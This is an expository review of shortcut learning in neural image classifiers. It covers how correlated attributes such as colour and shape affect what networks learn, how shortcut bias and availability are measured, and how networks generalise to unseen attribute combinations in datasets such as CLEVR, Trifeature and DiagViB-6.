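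Some tests remove an attribute instead of rearranging it. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) describes training images with a four-pixel border whose colour indicates the class with a set probability. One test set has the correct borders, another has no borders, and a third has the borders around plain grey. A network that does well on the grey images must be using the borders, since they contain no other information about the class. Results on the images without borders are harder to interpret. If every training image had a border, a network may do badly on these images just because they look unfamiliar. Balanced and inverted sets avoid most of this problem as long as the training data include some images of every combination of attribute values.

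### When is reliance on a correlated attribute an error?

If every object's shape is clearly visible, colour adds no information, and a classifier whose answer changes with colour is making a mistake. But suppose that in 20% of the images something hides everything about the object except its colour. The best strategy for data like the training set is then to use shape where it is visible and colour where it is not. This strategy is right for 80% of the images plus 95% of the remaining 20%, or 99% in total. It scores 90% on balanced images and 81% on inverted images.

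The classifier's predictions are reasonable given its training data, although a drop of 18 points would normally suggest a shortcut. A classifier that ignored colour and guessed when the shape wasn't visible would score 90% on all three sets. Which classifier is better depends on whether the correlation will hold where it is used. Funke and Vicol (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, describe the same trade-off, in which correlations can improve predictions from noisy data but models that exploit them fail when the correlations change.

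Hermann and colleagues therefore compare a network's reliance on the shortcut with that of an optimal classifier. They test both on a balanced set and measure how closely the answers follow each attribute. Reliance is the agreement with the shortcut attribute minus the agreement with the core attribute, scaled so that a classifier that uses only the shortcut scores +1 and one that uses only the core attribute scores −1. The shortcut bias is then

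bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier.

With a fifth of the objects hidden, the optimal classifier follows colour in 20% of the images and shape in 80%, which gives a reliance of −0.6. A network that followed colour in 40% and shape in 60% would have a reliance of −0.2. It would still use shape more than colour, but its bias would be +0.4 because its reliance is 0.4 higher than the optimal classifier's.

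The optimal classifier is easy to work out here, but in other datasets it can be hard to guess from the attributes' predictivities. In Hermann and colleagues' own data, each attribute is a number that tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other, with random noise that has a correlation of 0.6 between the two attributes. The core attribute has a predictivity of 90%. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, the optimal classifier gives it about 40% of the core attribute's weight. If it is below about 78%, the optimal weight is negative, even though the shortcut alone would classify most examples correctly. This happens because the two attributes share much of their noise, so a weak shortcut is more useful for cancelling the core attribute's noise than as evidence of the class.

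In rendered images, it is hard to know how legible the core attribute is. CLEVR's objects can be mostly hidden, and nobody has a formula for how well an ideal observer could tell a cube from a sphere from the visible part. A practical substitute is to train the same network on images in which colour and shape are independent. If it then classifies nearly every shape correctly, the shapes are legible, and any reliance on colour after training on correlated images is a real bias.

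### Scenes with several objects

When each image contains one object, attributes such as shape and colour can only be correlated within that object. In scenes with several objects, such as CLEVR's, the correlation can also be between objects (a red cube on the left makes a blue sphere on the right more likely) or between an object and the whole scene. Waterbirds, Square and the coloured borders correlate an object with the scene. Hermann and colleagues built images in which a circle and a square are correlated because the colour of each indicates the class.

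A researcher can easily introduce a correlation between objects in the same scene by accident. Suppose a researcher generates 10,000 scenes with six objects each and applies the matching rule to every object separately with *p* = 0.95. About 3,000 of the 60,000 objects will break the pattern, scattered over 26% of the scenes. The two-file method, with 9,500 scenes of red cubes and blue spheres and 500 of blue cubes and red spheres, also produces 3,000 exceptions, but they are all in 5% of the scenes. If one object in a scene breaks the pattern, so do the other five, so a network could learn to check a neighbouring object to find out which rule applies. Both methods give the same table of shapes and colours, with φ = 0.90, so the difference shows up only when the exceptions are counted by scene.

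The relevant correlation also depends on the task. If the network has to say whether a scene contains a cube, the relevant shortcut is whether the scene contains anything red. With the matching rule and six objects, the φ between those two facts is 0.73, not 0.90. The labels are also badly unbalanced, since on average 63 of every 64 scenes contain a cube.

### What a study needs to report

The most useful thing to publish is the number of training images in every cell and, for scenes with several objects, the number of scenes as well. "95% correlated" could describe the cubes and spheres, Waterbirds or a ten-class dataset, although these have different marginals and different amounts of mutual information. If a program drew the values at random, the counts also show how many counterexamples it actually produced. At *p* = 0.95, a set of 10,000 images will have about 500 counterexamples, with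 a standard deviation of about 22, but a set of 200 could easily have 6 or 14 instead of the expected 10.

Readers also need the test distributions and the accuracy for each combination of attribute values, with enough test images of the rare combinations. A test set of 1,000 images with the same correlation as the training set has only 50 that break the pattern, so readers can learn almost nothing about accuracy on those images from the overall score.

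Researchers usually train several networks, or save one at several stages, and the validation images they use can determine which one they pick. Suppose network X gets 99.5% of the pattern-following images right and 60% of the others, while network Y gets 97% and 95%. On validation images with the same correlation as the training images, X scores 97.5% and Y scores 96.9%. On balanced ones, X scores about 80% and Y scores 96%. Hermann and Lampinen gave their validation sets the same correlations as the training sets, as often happens with real data, and noted that uncorrelated ones would also have been reasonable. Müller and Berens chose by validation loss on held-out training data. Balanced validation images would favour networks that avoid the shortcut, but researchers need to know the shortcut in advance to use them, and must disclose that help for a comparison between methods to be fair.

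The same training setup can produce quite different networks, depending on their random starting weights and the order of the training images. Träuble and colleagues trained each configuration with five random seeds, and Hermann and colleagues averaged most of their results over ten runs. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* reports two seeds per setting for its experiment on celebrity faces, which is too few to estimate the spread. The spread can be large. On inverted eye scans, Müller and Berens's standard network averaged 74% over five runs, each on a different split of the training data, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

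## When several attributes predict the label, which one does a network learn?

When two attributes predict the label equally well, a network can fit the training images using either one, so which one it learns depends on the network and how it is trained. In experiments with synthetic images, networks with different designs and random starting weights mostly learn the same attribute, sometimes even when another attribute predicts the label better.

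### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen built Trifeature to study this. Each image is 224 pixels square and contains a shape tilted by up to 45 degrees and placed at random. They trained two image classifiers on it, AlexNet and the much deeper ResNet-50. In the first experiment, the three attributes were independent, and they trained each network to identify one of them. They then froze the network and trained linear probes to read all three attributes from its upper layers. They also trained the probes on images with independent attributes, since otherwise a "shape" probe could have scored well by reading colour.

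The probes could decode colour, shape and texture even from networks with random weights. They decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. They were less accurate on shape and least accurate on texture, but both were well above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven values. Training a network to name one attribute made that attribute easier to decode and the other two harder, although they stayed above chance.

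Hermann and Lampinen then made two attributes each predict the label perfectly. When shape and colour always went together, colour could be read almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet, and shape much less accurately. In two of the three layers they probed, shape was even harder to read than in the untrained network. The pattern was similar when shape and texture went together, with shape easier to read than texture. The order of readability was the same in ResNet-50.

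Colour, shape and texture also rank in that order by how easily they can be decoded from the untrained networks, so a quick test before training might predict which attribute a network will favour. The evidence is thin, though, because the researchers never paired colour with texture. That leaves only two comparisons, and random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time.

In a third experiment, one attribute predicted the label perfectly and another matched it with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The partly predictive attribute was no easier, and sometimes harder, to read from the trained network than from the untrained one, except at a probability of 0.9, where it was slightly easier.

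Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, ran a similar test with four attributes at once. They added colour to dSprites, a dataset of simple silhouettes, and trained networks on images in which colour, size, shape and orientation all indicated the same one of three classes. On balanced test images, the predictions of three very different kinds of network matched colour nearly 100% of the time. For two of them, predictions matched each of the other attributes about a third of the time, as expected by chance. The third, a small ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little over ten random starts. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks favoured size.

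It is less clear where in a network the attribute it doesn't rely on is lost. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compared layers trained on skewed data with layers trained on clean data to measure how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy on clean test images. Early layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and late layers mostly by forgetting the core attribute. No single layer was responsible, and the paper concludes that layer-by-layer remedies would have to be tailored to the dataset and network.

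### Easy against predictive

In all these experiments, the attribute the network relied on more was at least as predictive as the other. To separate the effect of ease from that of predictivity, Hermann and Lampinen used a task without images. The input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 encoded an easy attribute, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 encoded a hard one that depended on whether two of the digits were the same or different (the XOR function), which no linear layer can compute. The hard attribute matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did.

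When the easy attribute predicted the label correctly 80% of the time and the hard one 90%, a five-layer network relied more on the easy one. This is a mistake because the two attributes' errors are independent in this dataset, so when the attributes disagree, the hard one is right 69% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 against 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08). The best strategy is to ignore the easy attribute.

The hard attribute also largely disappeared from the representation. Probes could decode it reliably only from networks that used it, and nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones. The easy attribute could still be decoded fairly well even when it did not predict the label. When the easy attribute's predictivity was only 65%, the network learned it first and then shifted to the hard one during training. So networks learn an easy attribute first, and its predictivity affects whether they later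 shift to the hard one. The networks had only 256 training examples, which may have made this shift harder than it would be with more data.

### Availability

Hermann and colleagues call this ease of extraction availability, and built a dataset in which they could set it separately from predictivity. Each example has a label *y* of +1 or −1 and two hidden numbers, *z*₁ for the shortcut attribute and *z*₂ for the core attribute. Each *zᵢ* is drawn from a normal distribution with mean *yμᵢ* and variance 1. The sign of *zᵢ* predicts the label, so predictivity rises with *μᵢ*. It is 80% when *μᵢ* is 0.84 and 90% when *μᵢ* is 1.28.

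The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers,

*x* = *a*₁*z*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*z*₂*w*₂,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are random directions of length 1. The factor *aᵢ* is the attribute's amplification. Raising *a*₁ makes the shortcut take up more of the input but leaves its predictivity unchanged, much as printing a word in larger type does not make it truer. The other way to change availability is nesting, which passes an attribute through one or more layers of a random network before adding it to the input. The information survives, but the trained network has to undo more scrambling to reach it.

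To measure what a network uses, the researchers test it on a grid of 900 combinations of *z*₁ and *z*₂ and calculate

reliance = (2/*n*) ( |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*₁)| − |Σ *ŷ* sign(*z*₂)| ).

Here *n* is the number of test items and *ŷ* is the network's answer, coded as 1 or 0. The shortcut bias is this reliance minus the optimal classifier's reliance, as explained in the previous section.

When both attributes had a predictivity of 90%, the networks favoured the more amplified one. They also favoured a shortcut that was less predictive than the core attribute if the shortcut was amplified enough. Nesting the core attribute more deeply had a similar effect. The bias grew with the number of layers and was stronger in networks with nonlinear activation functions than in purely linear ones. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

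The team then drew the two numbers as shapes in an image, the shortcut as a circle and the core attribute as a square. Each shape's colour showed its value, and the circle's area represented amplification. The baseline area was 400 pixels, or 0.8% of the image, and the circle could be up to five times as large. A ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the circle as it grew. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network relied more on the circle than on the square, even when the circle was less predictive.

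CLEVR's large objects also cover roughly four times the image area of its small ones at the same distance from the camera. If the colours of a large and a small object in a CLEVR scene both predicted the label, a network would therefore probably rely more on the large object's colour.

### What the kernel theory explains

Hermann and colleagues also argue mathematically that this bias is unavoidable in nonlinear networks. Their argument relies on a very wide network behaving approximately like kernel regression, a method that predicts a new example's label from its similarity to the training examples. The similarity function, or kernel, depends on the network's design. For a linear network, it is the ordinary dot product. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), it also depends nonlinearly on the angle between two inputs.

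The argument asks how much the network's predictions change shape when the amplification of one attribute changes slightly. Call this sensitivity *ζ*₁ for the shortcut and *ζ*₂ for the core attribute. In the linear network the two are always equal. In the ReLU network they first differ at the ninth derivative, where

|*ζ*₁| − |*ζ*₂| = 5670 (*a*₁*a*₂*μ*₁*μ*₂)⁸ (*a*₁²*μ*₁² − *a*₂²*μ*₂²) / (*a*₁²*μ*₁² + *a*₂²*μ*₂²)⁹.

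Only the difference in the middle can be negative, so the attribute with the larger product *aμ* has more influence. If the two are equally predictive, the more available one has more influence. If the shortcut is right 80% of the time and the core attribute 90%, the shortcut has more influence when its amplification is more than about 1.5 times the core attribute's (1.28 / 0.84).

The result is elegant but rests on strong approximations. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic and assumes that the noise in the data is very small. With so little noise, each class shrinks almost to a point and both attributes classify nearly every example correctly, which is far from the 80% and 90% in the experiments. The linear result also follows almost automatically from the small-noise assumption, which leaves the linear kernel with only one pattern, so changing an amplification can rescale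 the predictions but can't change their shape. And because the sensitivities agree up to the eighth derivative, the formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the small-noise assumption "somewhat risky" and analyse linear networks without it. They treat the training set as a mixture of groups, such as the previous section's red cubes, blue cubes, red spheres and blue spheres. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) has patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue *λ*. The error along each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−*ηλt*), where *η* is the learning rate and *t* is training time. Large groups produce patterns with large eigenvalues, so the network learns these patterns first.

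Large groups also keep more influence after training has finished. In the simplest case, where the centres of the groups lie at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin, a group that makes up a share *π* of the data has the final weight

*w* = *π* / (*σ*² + *π*),

where *σ*² is the variance within the groups. With no variance, every group has a weight of 1, however small it is. Now take the table with 95% agreement, in which red cubes are 47.5% of the images and blue cubes 2.5%. With a variance of 0.1, the red cubes' weight is about four times the blue cubes', and with a variance of 1 it is 13 times as large. Noise within the groups therefore lets the common pattern drown out the counterexamples.

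Although this seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased, I think the two results are compatible because they measure different things. Lim and colleagues calculate the best linear fit to the training data and find that it relies on the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues measure bias by subtracting an optimal classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's. In their experiments the optimal classifier is also a linear fit, so a network that matched it would have no shortcut bias by their measure.

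Experiments also show that noise and batch size affect which attribute a network learns. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured handwritten digits and found that the networks relied mainly on colour early in training and on the digit's shape only later. Adding random noise unrelated to the label increased the reliance on colour, while updating the network on smaller batches reduced it. Their theory predicts that training on the whole dataset at once favours shortcuts and that small batches favour core attributes, provided the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each. Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with easy and hard attributes used the whole dataset at every step, which may have favoured the easy one. But Hermann and colleagues found large biases even with batches of 64.

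### What pretrained networks favour

Clevr-4, the version of CLEVR whose images can be sorted by texture, shape, colour or number of objects, tests which attribute a network's representations reflect most when no labels specify one. In *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023) computed representations of the Clevr-4 images using networks that others had trained on large collections of photographs. They used k-means, a standard algorithm, to group the representations into ten clusters of similar vectors, and checked how well the clusters matched the ten values of each attribute. Random clusters would score a little over 10%.

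| Network | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet labels | 13.2% | 76.8% | 15.2% | 12.9% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 12.4% | 78.7% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| DINOv2, trained on unlabelled images | 11.6% | 98.1% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| MAE, trained to fill in missing parts of images | 15.1% | 13.5% | 64.7% | 13.9% |

Nine of the ten networks tested favoured shape, and only MAE favoured colour. Networks favoured colour over shape in Trifeature, so the preference isn't a fixed property of neural networks. It probably depends on earlier training. Colour seldom identifies the kind of object in a photograph, but MAE learns by filling in missing pixels, so it needs to get the colours right.

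Vaze and colleagues also present the results as contradicting a well-known finding by Robert Geirhos and others that networks trained on ImageNet classify by texture more than by shape, but the two tests measure different things. Geirhos's team recorded how networks classified images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Clustering depends on which attribute accounts for the largest distances between representations, not on the network's classifications.

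A low score in the table doesn't mean that the attribute is missing, either. One set of clusters can't match four independent attributes, so at least three of the scores had to be poor. In *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that CLIP's clusters matched colour only 12% of the time, but a linear classifier trained on ten labelled images per colour reached 70%. When they removed the directions in CLIP's representation that correspond to descriptions of shapes, then kept only those for colours, the clusters matched colour 90% of the time. The same treatment raised texture only to 28%, so texture is either encoded more weakly or harder to pick out with words.

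The favoured attribute can still affect what a network learns next. Vaze and colleagues gave networks labels for some images from five of the ten classes and had them sort the rest, including images from the other five classes. A standard method starting from DINOv2, which had already been trained on 142 million images, sorted 87% of the images correctly by colour and 51% by count. A small ResNet-18 starting from random weights did better, with 97% and 68%. DINOv2 did help with texture (77% against 58%). The disadvantage depends on the starting network and the method. *GET* (2024) reports nearly 99% for shape, colour and count when starting from CLIP, with texture again the hardest.

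### How many counterexamples change the outcome?

A few images that break the correlation can make a network switch which attribute it relies on. Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) measured this in *DiagViB-6* for six attributes: position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture. Each image shows one handwritten digit, and which digit it is counts as its shape. For every pair of attributes, they trained a network to predict one attribute while the other was correlated with it, using three values of each and 43,740 training images.

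When two attributes were perfectly correlated, which one the network learned depended on the pair. A ResNet-18 trained to name shape followed hue instead, and scored 0% on test images where the two disagreed. Position beat every other attribute, and texture lost to all of them. Eulig and colleagues note that with shape and hue correlated, if naming shape gave an accuracy of *P*, naming hue gave about 1 − *P*. This is almost bound to happen, because the two tasks have the same training images and, apart from the class names, the same labels. In the test images the two attributes indicate different classes, so an answer can be right for only one of them.

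The researchers then let 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images break the correlation. Five percent is 2,187 images, or about 365 for each of the six mismatched combinations. At that level, accuracy on shape when it was paired with hue rose from 0% to 98%. At 10%, texture was the only attribute that networks still failed to learn properly.

How the counterexamples are spread also matters. In another series, Eulig and colleagues added whole combinations to the three that fit the correlation and showed all of them equally often. For networks that had to name size when it was correlated with hue, accuracy rose from 1% to 19% with one added combination, 42% with two and 53% with three. Even one added combination makes up a quarter of the training set, or nearly 11,000 counterexamples, five times as many as in the 5% condition. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these networks were tested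 on combinations they had never seen, while those in the 5% condition had seen a few hundred examples of each. Still, thousands of counterexamples of one kind may teach a network less about colour in general than a few hundred of every kind.

The percentage of training images that must break the correlation varies by dataset. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training images also break it, but accuracy on the worst group was only 60%. That 5% is just 240 images, and telling birds apart is much harder than telling three digits apart.

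Counterexamples can also reduce a network's reliance on a shortcut it has already learned. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes networks trained on small photographs in which a patch had become a misleading cue. Adding the patch to a test image changed the answer 33.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for networks trained on clean data. The researchers then trained the networks for five more rounds on ordinary images plus 50 counterexamples, and the rate fell to about 10%. Adding 50 comparable images without the patch reduced it only to about 25%, so most of the improvement came from the counterexamples. All five networks improved more with the counterexamples than with the control images. However, the rate remained well above that of the clean networks, and the researchers had to know about the patch to choose the counterexamples.

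### Do networks prefer simple attributes?

A popular explanation for this is simplicity bias. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines it as an "inborn preference" for simpler cues over complex ones, and adds that a model learns the easier cue when several would give perfect accuracy. This is circular if "easier" just means "the one that networks learn", so simplicity has to be measured independently of which cue the network learns.

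The readability of an attribute in an untrained network meets this condition, and it predicted which attribute the network would learn in Trifeature and in the task with easy and hard attributes. Another option is to train a network on each attribute alone and measure how long it takes to learn. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) did this and found that symbols took by far the most passes through the data, while every other cue took fewer than 100. When a low-level cue and the symbols both predicted the label, the network relied more on the low-level cue. It began to use the symbols as well when the researchers put false patterns into the easier cue.

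Accuracy on each attribute alone is less informative about which one a network will favor. In DiagViB-6, a ResNet-18 trained without any correlation between attributes reached only 62% on texture, so it is not surprising that the network favored the other attribute whenever texture and another attribute both predicted the label. But it reached at least 99% on each of the other five, and those accuracies don't predict that it would favor position over hue or hue over shape.

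Scimeca and colleagues define simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. They measure an attribute's simplicity by the complexity of the simplest function that reproduces its labels on the training set. They argue that far more settings of a network's weights implement simple functions than complex ones, so training is more likely to find a simple one. Their estimates of complexity agreed well with the order in which networks favoured the attributes. In principle, the definition does not depend on which attribute networks favour, but Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed exactly, and an estimate based on how easily networks fit the labels would partly depend on the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

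Amplification and pixel area avoid the problem because the experimenter sets them before training, so the circle and square are the most convincing evidence that availability causes the preference. The wider concept of availability is harder to defend. Hermann and colleagues introduce it as whatever makes a model more likely to use an attribute than statistics alone would predict. When their networks relied too heavily on the backgrounds of bird photographs, they concluded that the backgrounds must be more available. At that point, "more available" was only a name for the result, but they then tested the explanation by shrinking the backgrounds and removing their colour, which reduced the reliance.

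Lim and colleagues measure availability as the agreement between a set of labels and the kernel's strongest patterns:

*A* = *g*ᵀ*Kg* / (‖*g*‖² ‖*K*‖),

where *g* lists the labels and *K* is the table of similarities between training images. Anyone can calculate this for any attribute, and in digits with a patch in the corner it rose with the size of the patch, as it should. For photographs, however, they chose the "shortcut labels" by looking at the trained network's own predictions. It is hardly surprising that a network finds it easy to learn the labels it has just learned.

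Li and colleagues call one attribute a shortcut relative to another if the model's errors follow it more closely, and they prove that any model with less than perfect accuracy has some shortcut relative to the core attribute. By that standard, every mistake is a case of shortcut learning, so we can't use the definition to predict which mistakes a model will make.

Even with a sound measure, a ranking of attributes applies only to the values chosen for each attribute. Eulig and colleagues say that their choice of values was arbitrary and that their results don't show how strong a shortcut each attribute is in general. Red and blue are easy to tell apart, but two similar shades of green would presumably be harder. A good test would adjust the contrast between the colours until a network learned colour and shape equally fast when only one of them predicted the label, and then let both predict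 it. If the network still relied on colour every time, speed of learning could not fully explain the preference.

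## Can a network handle combinations of attributes it has never seen?

A network that codes shape and colour separately should recognise a red cube even if every cube in its training images was blue. Networks need this ability because no collection of images covers every combination. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that most possible adjective-noun pairs never occur in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. Some of the rare or missing pairs, such as "melted apple", are plausible.

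In controlled tests, networks handle some new combinations and fail on many others. Their success depends much more on the number of different combinations in the training set than on the number of images.

### CLEVR's own test

Johnson and colleagues built CoGenT to test this. In condition A, cubes have four of the eight colours and cylinders the other four, while spheres can be any colour. Condition B swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders, so red cubes, for example, appear only in B.

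The mutual information between shape and colour in condition A is two-thirds of a bit, and it comes entirely from the cubes and cylinders. Knowing that an object is a cube reduces the uncertainty about its colour from three bits to two, as does knowing that it is a cylinder, but knowing that it is a sphere does not reduce the uncertainty.

Johnson and colleagues trained their question-answering models on condition A and tested them on both conditions. On questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, the best model's accuracy fell from 85% in condition A to 51% in condition B. On spheres, which have the same range of colours in both conditions, each model did about equally well in A and B. On questions about the material of cubes and cylinders, the best model's accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%, and the other models showed no gap.

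A score of 51% in condition B is much better than the model would get by guessing the colour from the shape. Guessing would score 25% in condition A and zero in condition B, because no cube in condition B has a colour that the model associates with cubes. Suppose that the model either reads the colour correctly or guesses one of the shape's four training colours. To score 85% in condition A, it must read the colour 80% of the time (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.85). In condition B every guess is wrong, so it must read the colour 51% of the time. It could therefore still read most of the colours it could read before, but in about 29% of the questions, its learned associations between shape and colour stopped it from reading a colour that it would have read in condition A. This is a rough estimate, since some errors come from looking at the wrong object.

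Material is independent of shape and colour in both conditions, so the model had learned no association that would mislead it. The nine points it lost may come from the wording of the questions, because answering "What material is the red cube?" requires it to find a kind of object it has never seen.

CoGenT also has a flaw that Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*. CoGenT restricts the images but not the questions, so a training question can mention a red cube. In condition A, the answer to "Are there any red cubes?" is always no, so models may learn that red cubes don't exist, which is not quite the same as never having seen one.

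Researchers still use CoGenT to compare new methods. *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA* (Du, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attempts to help models with new combinations, including splitting each question into subtasks, pretraining on images with text, and adding altered examples to the training data. The paper's new method changes one concept in the network's internal features, such as red to yellow, and trains the network to change its answer to match. The paper reports that this method beat the previous best result on CoGenT by 1.5%.

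A method like this supplies the missing combinations, or something close to them, during training. That is useful in practice, but it builds in the assumption that colour and shape can vary separately, so a good score doesn't show that a network would learn this from the images. Large models trained on images from the web have almost certainly seen red cubes, so condition B contains nothing new for them. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues warn against using their test on models that were not trained on the matching training set.

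### More images or more combinations?

CoGenT has a single training set and tests only combinations of colour and shape. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues therefore built CLEVR-HOPE, which holds out 29 pairs of attribute values, one at a time. Each pair has its own training set of 560,000 images with questions. If the pair is "rubber cylinder", no rubber cylinder appears in any training image or question.

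The researchers then run two kinds of test, one of which uses ordinary CLEVR scenes and questions. The other shows a single object and asks only whether it matches a description, which separates trouble recognising the new combination from trouble reasoning about a crowded scene. They compare accuracy on the held-out pair with accuracy on familiar pairs and call the difference the systematicity gap.

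The main model tested was LXMERT, a transformer that processes images and text together. With enough training data, models usually recognised new attribute pairs. On the single-object test, accuracy exceeded 75%, the score for always answering no, in over 93% of cases. More training data raised accuracy on both familiar and new pairs, but the gap between them levelled off at five to six percentage points on ordinary scenes and six to eight on single objects.

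The size of the gap depended heavily on which two attributes were paired. For attributes that can combine in only six ways, such as material and shape, the gap settled at 7 to 14 points. It was usually close to zero for material and colour, which can combine in 16 ways, and for colour and shape, which can combine in 24. To check whether the gap was small for these pairs only because colour is an easy attribute, the researchers also trained models on 4, 8, 16 or 24 combinations of colour and shape. Again, the gap was larger with fewer combinations.

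The networks may have benefited from a weaker correlation between the two attributes rather than from the variety itself. Removing one cell from a small table leaves a stronger correlation than removing one from a large table. If the remaining combinations are equally common, the mutual information between the attributes is 0.17 bits for a table of six cells, 0.06 for 16 and 0.05 for 24.

The (n, k) experiments of Uselis and colleagues help to separate these explanations. They take two attributes with *n* values each, which gives a table of *n*² combinations, and train a network on a diagonal band of the table so that every value occurs in exactly *k* combinations. For *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the training set might look like this:

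| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | seen | seen | new |
| Sphere | new | seen | seen |
| Cylinder | seen | new | seen |

All the values are equally common, so the mutual information is log₂(*n*/*k*), which is 0.58 bits for this table. When *k* = 1, each attribute determines the other, and the mutual information is log₂ *n*.

The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks from random weights to name both attributes. They used dSprites (only the hearts), Shapes3D, coloured handwritten digits, photorealistic renderings of animals in various settings, and FSprites, a set of irregular outlines they drew for the purpose. They also made the test as easy as they could by using the test images to pick the best version of each network.

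With *n* = 3 and *k* = 2, the networks named both attributes almost perfectly on familiar combinations. On new ones, accuracy on the digits fell by about 78 points to about 22%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. This would make sense if the network relied on colour, because the colour in a new combination had appeared in training only with other digits. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute fell little, from 3 points for the orientation of the outlines to 17 for object colour in Shapes3D. This fits the previous section's finding that networks favour one attribute when two are correlated, since accuracy would then fall mainly on the other attribute.

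More images of the same combinations did not close the gap. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 1, the researchers raised the number of training images from 7,500 to 30,000, and to 120,000 for two datasets, but accuracy on new combinations stayed 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. This was almost inevitable because, when every shape has exactly one colour, any number of images will fit "name the shape" and "name the colour" equally well. More images also did not help in a better test, which used MPI3D's photographs of a robot arm with *k* = 2.

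Seeing more combinations in training did help networks handle new ones. With the training set fixed at 60,000 images of coloured digits, a network scored 66.0% on new combinations when it had seen each digit in four of ten colours, and 95.1% when it had seen each in eight. A vision transformer scored 71.0% and 94.5% in the same two conditions, so the result doesn't depend on one type of network.

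Going from four colours to eight also reduces the mutual information from 1.32 bits to 0.32. But Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on new combinations also rose when they increased *n* and kept *k* the same, which makes the correlation stronger. With *k* = 2, for example, the mutual information rises from 0.58 bits for three values to 2.32 bits for ten. A weaker correlation therefore can't be the whole explanation. Having more values to tell apart also seems to help, perhaps because the network can less easily learn each combination as a separate case.

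### When two combinations per value are enough

Uselis and colleagues also prove that a network could, in principle, manage with very few combinations. They assume that the representation is a sum of one vector for each attribute value:

*f*(shape *i*, colour *j*) = *uᵢ* + *vⱼ*.

If so, *k* = 2 is enough to build a linear classifier that gets all the remaining *n*(*n* − 2) combinations right. The proof first recovers the separate vectors for shapes and colours from the combinations in the training set, then uses them to build the classifier.

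Suppose that a network represents each image by two numbers, and that the six familiar combinations in the table above have these representations:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | (7, 2) | (8, 0) | ? |
| Sphere | ? | (2, 6) | (0, 7) |
| Cylinder | (1, 2) | ? | (0, 1) |

Changing a cylinder from red to green adds (0, 1) − (1, 2) = (−1, −1). In a sum, a given colour change has the same effect on every shape, so the green cube must be at (7, 2) + (−1, −1) = (6, 1). Similarly, the red sphere is at (1, 8) and the blue cylinder is at (2, 0).

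Knowing where the new combinations lie is not enough to classify them. Shape is easy to classify in the example, because cubes have a large first number, spheres have a large second number and cylinders have neither. Colour is harder, because the three red objects form a triangle and the green ones form the same triangle moved by (−1, −1). The triangles overlap, so no straight line can separate red from green. The theorem therefore also assumes that the shape vectors and the colour vectors vary in separate directions, with *n* − 1 directions for each attribute. Three shapes and three colours need four directions, but the example has only two. If two more coordinates depended only on colour, a classifier could use those and ignore the shape.

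The published proof wrongly treats the 2*n* equations for the vectors as having a unique solution, but the result still holds. Adding any vector to all the shape vectors and subtracting it from all the colour vectors leaves every sum unchanged, so the equations alone don't determine the vectors. However, the proof has already centred the vectors so that they add up to zero for each attribute, and this condition makes the solution unique.

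Two combinations per value are also not enough if the table splits into separate blocks. Suppose that cubes and spheres are red or blue, while cylinders and cones are green or yellow. Every value occurs in two combinations, but no sequence of changes leads from a red cube to a green one. The diagonal band avoids this by linking all the values. CoGenT's training set links them too, because its spheres have every colour. If the representation were a sum, then

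red cube = grey cube + red sphere − grey sphere.

A network with such a representation would have all the information it needs for condition B.

The main limitation is that networks seem to develop such representations only after they have seen most of the combinations. Uselis and colleagues measured how well a sum of separate vectors explained the variation in a representation. When training included under 10% of the combinations, the two attributes were hard to read from the representation, and accuracy on new combinations was no better than chance. Between about 25% and 75%, a probe trained on every combination could read both attributes perfectly, but the network itself got only 60% to 80% of new combinations right. Above 75%, the sum explained more than 80% of the variation, and accuracy on new combinations passed 90% on most datasets. So when a network starts from random weights, few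 combinations are left to generalise to by the time it meets the theorem's condition.

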